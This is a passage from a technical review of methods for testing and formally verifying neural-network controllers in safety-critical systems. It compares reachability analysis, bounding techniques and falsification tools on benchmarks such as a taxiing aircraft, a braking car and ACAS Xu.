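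In a test that started from a single taxiing cell, composition reduced the number of successors from 18 to 13. After two steps, the original method gave 55 cells, composition gave 40, and composition with unrolling gave 25. When Cai and colleagues repeated the forward analysis from the full starting region, the final sets contained 661, 383 and 240 cells, respectively. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only composition with unrolling could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

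Unrolling also solves the problem of the slow, distant car. Over two steps, the car can lose 0.3 m/s by braking at only 9% of full force, so analyzing both steps together can show that it stops. But each extra step adds another copy of the generator and controller, along with a new set of latent variables. On the taxiing system, the two-step analysis took about 77 times as much computing time as the one-step analysis.

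### Tighter bounds and smaller cells

Verifiers usually replace each rectified linear unit with a simpler shape that contains it. If the unit's input $x$ lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, its output $y$ satisfies

$$\alpha x \ \le\ y\ \le\ \frac{u\,(x-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

Any slope $\alpha$ in that range gives a valid lower bound, but some give tighter results for a particular question. Tuning the relaxation means adjusting these slopes, usually by gradient descent, to make the final bound as tight as possible. Splitting the cell narrows the range from $l$ to $u$. For a range from −1 to 1, the upper line is 0.5 too high at $x=0$, and for a range from −0.5 to 0.5 it is 0.25 too high. If a split puts the whole range on one side of zero, the unit is linear and its bound is exact.

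Tighter methods take longer. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, a revised version of the work on deterministic world models, compared four on a braking system over 20 steps. The table shows the average width of the computed range for the safety margin, without any splitting:

| Bounding method | Width of range (m) | Time per starting box (s) |
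|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 1.96 | 0.13 |
| Linear bounds, forward and backward | 0.62 | 1.85 |
| Linear bounds, backward through the network | 0.23 | 98 |
| Approximate star sets | 0.21 | 149 |

A full analysis needs thousands of such calculations, so Geng and colleagues chose the second method. The fastest method failed on two of their four problems, where it could not decide any part of the starting region, however finely they divided it within the time limit.

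On average, the image generator and controller networks caused 67% to 78% of the excess width, depending on the system, and the equations of motion caused the rest. For starting boxes 10% as wide as the full region, the networks' share was 83% to 96%, because a wide range of states produces a wide range of images.

A verification program that divides the starting region into cells must choose which state variable to split. Halving all four variables of a system turns one cell into 16, which is too many to do every time. For each variable, Geng and colleagues simulate a run from the centre of each half, then split the variable for which the controller's actions differ most between the two runs. When the task is balancing a pole on a cart, a single image does not show the cart's speed, but the speed changes the images that follow. A rule that considered only the current image never split the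 speed variable and left 86% of the starting region undecided. Splitting every variable left 22% undecided, and Geng and colleagues' rule left 8%. On a four-variable braking problem, however, their rule still left 56% undecided.

### Combining forward and backward analysis

Akinwande and colleagues combine several of these remedies, applying those that need more computation only where the others fail. They first simulate 5,000 runs from each cell of the braking problem and set aside any cell from which a run hits the obstacle. For the other cells, they calculate forward bounds, tune the relaxations, and split each cell into as many as 36 smaller ones (144 in three cases). A cell counts as verified only if all its parts are verified. For cells that remain undecided, they unroll several steps, as Cai and colleagues do, and finally combine forward and backward analysis.

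Forward bounds widen with every step, so a proof that must follow the car until it stops often fails near the end. Akinwande and colleagues therefore stop the forward calculation partway and work backward from the collision. If no state in the forward set can lead to a collision in the time left, the cell is safe.

Some backward arguments do not require images. The car loses 2.53 m/s per second even without braking, so from 8 m/s it stops within 13 m, whatever the network outputs. If the forward bounds show that the car has slowed to 8 m/s while still 20 m away, the proof is complete. By the same calculation, more than a third of the benchmark's starting states are safe even if the controller never brakes.

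Akinwande and colleagues used the combined analysis to verify 58% of the cells they verified on the grayscale version, plain forward bounds for 34%, and tuning and splitting for 8%. Unrolling verified only three cells, and the researchers have not yet determined why it contributed so little. On the colour version, the combined analysis accounted for 90% of the verified cells. Each cell is credited to a single analysis, so these figures don't show how many cells each analysis could have verified alone.

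The procedure builds on two 2026 methods by Akinwande and colleagues for controllers that receive the state directly. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* combines forward and backward analysis, and *Closing the Loop* supplies part of the method for bounding and splitting. The program calculates the bounds in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and Akinwande and colleagues do not claim that the new results are sound against rounding errors in the bounding software.

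### Why attention is expensive to verify

A convolutional layer's weights are fixed after training, so its output is a linear function of its input, and a verifier can track it exactly. An attention layer calculates some of its weights from the image and multiplies them by other features of the same image. A verifier that tracks only the range of each factor has to allow for combinations that never occur. For example, if $x$ lies between −1 and 1, $x^2$ is never negative, but the product of two unrelated numbers in that range can be −1. Attention also normalises its weights by dividing exponentials by their sum, which is also hard to bound tightly.

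Akinwande and colleagues gave three perception networks about ten hours each on a high-end graphics processor, with the same image model and the same cells to start on:

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells verified | Minutes per verified cell | Average distance error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 5 | 0.384 |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 11 | 0.383 |
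| Original size, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 58 | 0.166 |

The first two networks have similar sizes and errors, so attention itself roughly doubled the time per cell. The third network is 15 times as large as the second, which probably explains much of its further slowdown, although there was no convolutional network of that size for comparison. The hardest network to verify was also more than twice as accurate as the other two, so an engineer who chooses a network because it is easy to verify may get worse perception.

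### Calculating the image from known geometry

A proof does not need a generator if the image follows from the geometry of a known scene. In a simple pinhole camera with focal length $l$, a point at sideways distance $x$ and depth $z$ appears at a distance of

$$l\,\frac{x}{z}$$

from the centre of the image. Suppose that the edge of a runway is 20 m to one side of an aircraft and 400 m ahead. If the aircraft's sideways position is uncertain by 2 m either way, the edge appears between $0.045\,l$ and $0.055\,l$ from the centre. A verifier can pass such ranges on to the network. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) uses bounds based on geometry to verify a vision-based landing system. Geng and colleagues note that the approach works best in structured settings such as runways and road lanes. It can give a real proof, but only about the scene in the model, so a shadow or worn paint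 that the model leaves out is not covered.

*Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, by Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, uses the finite size of pixels. If the camera moves so little that every corner of every object stays in the same pixel, the image does not change. The program divides the starting region into these image-invariant regions and runs the network once for each. Every position in a region leads to the same command, so the whole region moves together. The program then divides the region again at its new location. Because it runs the network without analysing its internals, a large network adds little difficulty.

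The amount of computation needed for verification depends on the scene. In one example, a simulated drone follows a road using a 49-by-49-pixel camera and chooses between turning left, turning right and going straight. A corner 14.5 m away moves to a new pixel each time the drone flies about 21 cm sideways. With 200 corners at that distance, the image changes about once per millimetre of sideways flight, and the number of regions to follow grows exponentially with the number of steps.

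The basic version therefore timed out after 30 minutes on most of the more detailed scenes. A second version groups the regions that lead to the same command, tracks them together and checks whether any collision it finds is real. It reached a verdict on all 17 scenes, usually for a starting cube with 1 cm sides and a flight of 9.5 m. In the most detailed scene, which had 286 triangles, Habeeb and colleagues could prove safety only for a quarter of the cube around one starting point.

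Both versions give proofs for a still scene with fixed colours and a drone that always faces the same way. To support the use of synthetic scenes, Habeeb and colleagues cite a track test in which 93.3% of the behaviours that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. This result is encouraging for testing, but it gives much weaker assurance than the certainty a proof provides inside the model.

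### Reachability from simulator images

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability calculates the margin of satisfaction for the path from every starting state. For the taxiing aircraft, with $\ell(s) = 10-|p|$, this margin is

$$V(s) = \min_{\tau}\ \ell(s_\tau)$$

All states with $V(s)\le0$ lead to failure. $V(s)$ is the smaller of $\ell(s)$ and the value of the state that the aircraft reaches a moment later, so the program can compute it by working backward over a grid of states instead of simulating a whole run from each one. This requires the controller's action at each grid point.

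In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal obtain these actions by rendering an image in X-Plane at every grid point and running the network on it. They use full colour images and include the distance along the runway in the state, so the grid has 101 × 101 × 101 points, or about a million. The calculation took 6.5 hours, and they estimate that simulating a full run from every point would take 67.5 days.

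The result is an approximation, not a proof, because the program has to estimate what happens between grid points, which are 22 cm apart across the runway and 1.5 m apart along it. It also uses only one image for each state, taken at one time of day. But the images come from the simulator itself, so the failures do not depend on the accuracy of an image generator.

Chakraborty and Bansal compared the unsafe set with the one for perfect perception. Most of the difference lay near the edges of the runway, where an aircraft pointing outward sees little of the runway. The unsafe set was also larger on the right side than on the left, because the camera is on the right wing and sees less of the runway from that side.

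The unsafe set in the morning was unusually large for an aircraft starting 110 m along the runway. The images showed that the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered toward it until the aircraft left the runway. The aircraft taxied safely when the researchers covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, and also at 9 pm, when the marking was too dark to see. From a start at 190 m near the left edge, the aircraft left the runway only at night, because the network could no longer detect the centreline clearly in the dark.

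Random simulation needed an average of 145 runs to produce one failure caused by the marking, and Chakraborty and Bansal present this as an advantage of their method. But at six seconds per run, 145 runs take only about 15 minutes, far less than the 6.5 hours their calculation takes. The calculation is worth running when an engineer wants a map of all the unsafe starts, for instance to compare morning with night or to choose where to collect more training images.

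## What do testing and verification each find on the same controller?

Researchers have both tested and formally analysed the aircraft taxiing and car braking systems. The test results seem to conflict with the formal analysis for the aircraft but agree closely with it for the car.

### The taxiing aircraft

In the stress test by Julian and colleagues, noise that changed each pixel by at most 0.028 took the aircraft off the runway in 26 seconds. Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, with a heading within 10° of straight ahead, is near the centreline after 16 seconds and stays there. When Cai and colleagues repeated the analysis with the same grid and starting region, the result settled after 22 seconds with the original method and after 26 seconds, on a smaller region, with their tightest method. These results describe where the aircraft ends up, not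 whether it leaves the runway on the way. Katz and colleagues also proved that the aircraft never leaves the runway if it starts in a large region of states. That region excludes states near the edge with the aircraft pointing outward, from which it may not turn back in time.

Both results can hold because they cover different images. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and Katz and colleagues left adding pixel noise to future work. The proof also covers sequences that were not in the stress test, because the latent variables can change freely from one image to the next, so dashes and gaps in the centreline may appear in any order. All the training images come from a single 200-metre stretch of runway, which the aircraft crosses in 40 seconds, so a guarantee for all later times assumes that the rest of the runway looks the same. This assumption matters because a crossing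 runway and a marking beside the runway each caused errors in other taxiing networks.

The stress test and the proof also model the aircraft and its steering differently. In the stress test, X-Plane computed the aircraft's motion, and the steering law set a rudder command. The proof uses a different steering law and two equations of motion in which the heading responds to the steering immediately, without inertia. At a noise limit of 0.035, the adversary could push the X-Plane aircraft off to the left only after swinging it to the right.

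Under the proof's equations, swinging the aircraft from side to side hardly helps to push it further off the centreline. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centreline and image errors change each steering command by up to $w$ degrees. A constant error of $w$ degrees makes the aircraft settle $p$ metres from the centreline, where $0.74\,p = w$. For small angles, no other sequence of errors within the same limit takes it noticeably further. To push the aircraft past 10 m, the errors would have to exceed 7.4°, which corresponds to misreading the position by 10 m. The 0.028 noise might therefore not defeat the second controller at all. Running the same noise search on that controller would settle the question, but neither study did so.

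### The generator's error and the dangerous noise

Akinwande and colleagues report that the proof's generator has a root mean square error of 0.041 over all the pixels of 1,002 images. The change that caused a failure was limited to 0.028 at any pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in both cases. Changing every pixel by 0.028 would give a root mean square of 0.028, so the generator's error is about one and a half times as large on the same measure.

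This could mean that the proof leaves out images that matter, because it gives no guarantee for a real image that differs from every generated one by as much as the dangerous noise. But 0.041 probably overstates the difference. Akinwande and colleagues set both latent variables to the middle of their range, so the generated images could not switch between a dash and a gap to match the real ones. The proof covers the whole range, which may contain a much closer match.

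Alternatively, the pattern of the error may matter more than its size, since random noise limited to 0.035 did little harm in the stress test. Katz and colleagues also found that the network's estimates scatter about equally on real and generated images. Simulated runs from nine starting positions looked similar with both kinds of image.

However, the generator can be wrong about a feature the network relies on. In the worst match that Katz and colleagues found, the line at the edge of the runway was at a slightly wrong angle. The network relies on those lines, since the stress test disrupted it partly by darkening them.

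Comparing steering angles would be more informative than comparing pixels. The proof uses the images only to calculate the range of steering angles possible in each cell, so it also holds for a real image that the generator cannot produce, as long as the controller's steering angle on that image is within the cell's range. An engineer could run the controller on real images and count how often the angle falls outside the cell's range. The existing 10,000 images are too few to check all 16,384 cells, but X-Plane can render more.

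### Verdicts on the braking car

For the braking car, Cai and colleagues first simulated 5,000 runs from random starts in each of the 10,000 cells. At 20 braking commands a second, they found a collision in 3,463 cells. They then tried to prove the others safe. Analysing one control step at a time verified no cells, analysing two together verified 384, and analysing three together verified 2,669, which left 3,868 cells unresolved.

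Akinwande and colleagues resolved every cell of the same system. They proved 3,867 of the open cells safe and found a failure in one. The table includes the other versions of the benchmark:

| System | Commands per second | Analysis | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale, GAN | 20 | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | – |
| Grayscale, GAN | 20 | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
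| Grayscale, GAN | 10 | Cai and colleagues | 5,739 | 3,521 | 740 | 374 |
| Grayscale, GAN | 5 | Cai and colleagues | 6,035 | 3,617 | 348 | – |
| Colour, GAN, attention | 10 | Cai and colleagues | 5,707 | 3,517 | 776 | 3,609 |
| Colour, world model, convolutional | 20 | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

(The appendix by Cai and colleagues swaps the labels for 5 and 20 commands per second. The table follows their main text.)

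Akinwande and colleagues compare their 1,043 GPU-hours with 374 for the earlier method. The comparison is rough because the 374 reported by Cai and colleagues is for 10 commands a second and is a total over a mix of machines. The new method used less than 10 GPU-hours on the 2,669 cells that the earlier one had verified, or under 14 seconds per cell, and about 1,030 GPU-hours on the cells that the earlier one had left unresolved, or 16 minutes per cell.

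Random simulation had thus missed only one failing cell in 10,000. This is not very surprising, because a cell is only 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s, so 5,000 random starts lie less than a centimetre apart in distance. The generator's latent variables also have a very narrow range and may hardly change the image. The proofs added most in the cells where simulation had found no failures. In each of these, 5,000 safe runs had shown only that, with 95% confidence, fewer than about 0.06% of random runs fail. The proof showed that none fail for the images in the model.

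### Cells that no controller could save

Many of the falsified cells say little about the neural network, because the car could not have stopped in time under any controller. At a constant deceleration $a$, a car with speed $v$ stops within

$$D_a(v) = \frac{v^2}{2a} + 0.025\,v$$

The second term appears because the simulation moves the car at its old speed throughout each 0.05 s step. Full braking gives $a$ = 7.93 m/s². By this formula, about 3,300 cells contain at least one start from which even immediate full braking is too late. Such cells cannot be proved safe, so all of them must be among the 3,464 that Akinwande and colleagues falsified.

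That leaves about 150 falsified cells in which a better controller could have prevented every collision. The grid has 100 speed rows, so this averages about 1.5 cells, or 0.9 m of distance, per row. The grayscale controller therefore stops the car nearly as well as its brakes allow.

The same formula identifies cells that are safe under any controller. With no braking, $a$ is 2.53 m/s², and the car still stops in time from about 3,770 cells. A calculation that ignored the camera would have verified about 1,100 more cells than Cai and colleagues did.

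So the controller decides the outcome in only about 2,900 of the 10,000 cells. This is the region of uncertainty again, with full braking and no braking as the two extremes. Akinwande and colleagues verified about 95% of these cells and falsified about 5%. The overall figures of 65% verified and 35% falsified mostly reflect the benchmark's range of starting distances and speeds.

### The unfinished colour version

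The released colour system uses a GAN and a perception network that both contain attention. Akinwande and colleagues could not analyse it because the problem did not fit in the memory of a high-end graphics processor. They substituted their own colour world model and a convolutional perception network, so their colour results do not apply directly to the released controller.

After 550 GPU-hours, the procedure had resolved just over 80% of the cells for the colour version. Of the 1,825 that remain, it has failed on three and has not yet analysed the rest. The grayscale version took 160 GPU-hours for the first 80% and 880 for the remainder. If the colour version follows the same pattern, the full analysis will take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

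The physical limits are the same with colour images. The controller therefore matters in at least 900 of the 4,677 verified cells, and full braking would have prevented every collision in about 180 of the 3,498 falsified cells. Some of those collisions may depend on sudden jumps in the sun's altitude, which would not happen on a real drive.

### Collisions that random simulation missed

Random simulation works well on the braking car because its state has only two variables. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed a harder system in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its developers compressed a large table of rules into 45 small neural networks. Every second, one of these networks advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. The networks receive the positions and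 speeds of the two aircraft directly rather than from camera images.

The assumptions favour the controller. The sensors are exact, the aircraft follows each advisory at once, and the other aircraft, the intruder, flies straight at constant speed. A failure means that the two come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. The search works backward from the failures:

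1. Divide all the failure states into groups, 1,267,200 in the first attempt.
2. For each group and each advisory, run the equations of motion backward by one second to find the states that lead into it.
3. Round those states to a grid and run the network on every rounded state. Keep the states for which the network really gives that advisory.
4. Repeat from the states that remain, until none are left or the two aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range.

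A path that gets back to that distance is a failure of a controller with rounded inputs, so Bak and Tran replay the path with the original network. They make the grid finer and search again if the aircraft miss each other.

The goal was to prove the system safe over its whole operating range, but the search usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft is already moving clear of an intruder approaching from behind, and the network turns it back into the intruder's path. In another, the advice flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder passes from −180° to 180°. The network's input jumps by a full turn even though the aircraft have hardly moved.

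For comparison, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations. A batch contained 17 failures on average when both aircraft were at the same height, and 0.07 when the vertical separation shrank to zero during the run. At the lower rate, about 93% of batches would contain no failures.

In all the shrinking-separation failures found in simulation, the protected aircraft flew at 343 feet per second or less, but the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second. A tester who relied on the simulations might have wrongly concluded that only slow aircraft were in danger.

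These simulations started from uniformly random points, so an adaptive search might have found the failures they missed. The backward search ignores likelihood, so it does not show how often such encounters occur in service. Its advantage is that every path it follows ends in a collision, whereas almost every random run ends safely. A forward over-approximation that touches the unsafe region does not identify a real failure.

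Bak and Tran proved safety for a restricted case, in which the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million groups of states. It applies only to the controller with rounded inputs, so a developer who wanted the guarantee would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. The method needs no access to the weights, and a larger network adds little difficulty, but the number of inputs must be small, which rules out raw images. The taxiing generator has only four inputs, so a similar search may be feasible there if the latent variables are rounded too.

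### Using proofs to narrow a search

A failed proof can still show which parts of the system are worth testing. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) applies this idea to controllers written as ordinary code. Its largest example is an engine controller with four branches, one of which runs at each step, so ten steps allow about a million sequences of branches.

RampoNN uses one neural network to predict the engine's behaviour and another to calculate the margin of satisfaction. For each partial sequence of branches, it bounds the margin over all possible continuations. If the lower bound is positive, the continuations are all safe and RampoNN drops them. It passes the undecided sequences to S-TaLiRo, a standard falsification tool.

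In tests with a three-hour limit, RampoNN found the most failures and was the only method to find the engine controller failures that needed ten steps. S-TaLiRo ran out of time when it had to search every sequence separately. When Tsujio and colleagues built the two models from rectified linear units, the bounds were so loose that the program could rule out almost nothing, and this version also ran out of time. The bounds help only if they are tight enough to exclude large parts of the search.

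S-TaLiRo does better when it searches the whole control loop at once. In tests of an earlier tool, *Rampo* (2024), S-TaLiRo found 9 failures by itself, and *Rampo* found those and 5 others. The comparison favours *Rampo* because it tries to list every failing sequence, while S-TaLiRo looks for a single failing run.

Tsujio and colleagues also used RampoNN to repair a controller. RampoNN found a failure in the first version in 40 seconds. The programmer added a safety mode, and RampoNN took about a minute to find a new failure in the switch to that mode. It found no failure in the third version after 17 minutes. However, that version has the same code as the engine controller in which the earlier experiment found failures. The two experiments may have used different settings, but the 17-minute search is weak evidence that the final code is safe.

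The same division of labour would work for a neural controller, with cells of starting states in place of branches of code. For the taxiing aircraft, a tester could skip the cells that the proof covers and search only from the others. This would be valid only for generated images, so a tester who added pixel noise would have to search the verified cells as well.

### Competition results

Developers of verification and falsification tools compare them every year at ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 round on neural controllers, which had four tools and 12 benchmarks. All the controllers receive the state directly. One tool, CORA, verified 14 of 23 problems, falsified 7 and left 2 undecided.

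These tools combine testing and proof. For most benchmarks, CORA first simulates random runs and attempts a proof only if none fails. If a run fails, CORA checks that single run with reachability analysis, in case numerical error caused the apparent failure.

One benchmark uses VerticalCAS, a set of networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. Under the assumption that the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, CORA proved the system safe for initial descent rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and showed it was unsafe for 25.5 and 28.5.

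In a spacecraft docking problem, the simulated runs looked stable, but the computed reachable set grew until the proof failed, so CORA left the problem undecided. CORA verified a controller that balances a pole on a cart only after shrinking the starting region to 40% of its original width in each of four dimensions, so the proof covers less than 3% of the original region.

Training also affects how easy a controller is to verify. In a navigation problem where a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. It took 2.3 seconds to verify a second controller, which was trained on sets of possible states instead of single states.

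Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) report on the competition's separate falsification category in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*. Eight tools took part, and the organisers checked the submitted failures against the requirements. The category's benchmarks include a neural controller for a levitating magnet and the steam condenser on which Yaghoubi and Fainekos tested their gradient search. None of the neural controllers in this category appears among the 12 verification benchmarks, so the competition does not directly compare falsification with verification.

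Some falsification tools also rely on human insight. ATheNA's developers studied each model and wrote a hint for each requirement. For the condenser, the hint directs the search to make the steam flow vary as much as possible near the end of the run. A quick success with such a hint partly reflects how well the developers understood the system.

### Comparison of the methods

The methods differ most in what a tester can conclude when they report no failure. The costs below come from different systems and computers, so they indicate scale only:

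| Method and example | Assumptions | Access | Cost | Possible verdict | If it reports no failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation, braking car | Realistic simulator, known distribution of starts and disturbances | Ability to run the controller | 50 million runs | A failure that others can replay | The failure probability is probably below a calculable limit |
| Adaptive stress testing, taxiing aircraft | Realistic simulator, disturbance model | Ability to run the controller; also its weights, for worst-case pixel noise | 1 to 6 hours with tree search | A failure, ideally the most likely one | The search may have missed one, and there is no limit on the probability |
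| Guided falsification, engine controller | Accurate model of the engine with a known error limit | The controller's code | 17 minutes for the final version | A failure, or proof that some sequences are safe | The dropped sequences are safe, but the others may still fail |
| Backward search, ACAS Xu | Exact sensors, intruder flying straight | Ability to run the network, equations of motion | Under a minute for a failure, 32 minutes for a restricted proof | A failure of the original network, or a proof for rounded inputs | If the search is complete, the controller with rounded inputs is safe |
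| Verification with generated images, braking car | Accurate image model and equations of motion | All the weights | 1,043 GPU-hours, including simulation | Verified or unresolved; simulation supplies the falsified cells | A verified cell is safe within the model; an unresolved one may be safe or unsafe |
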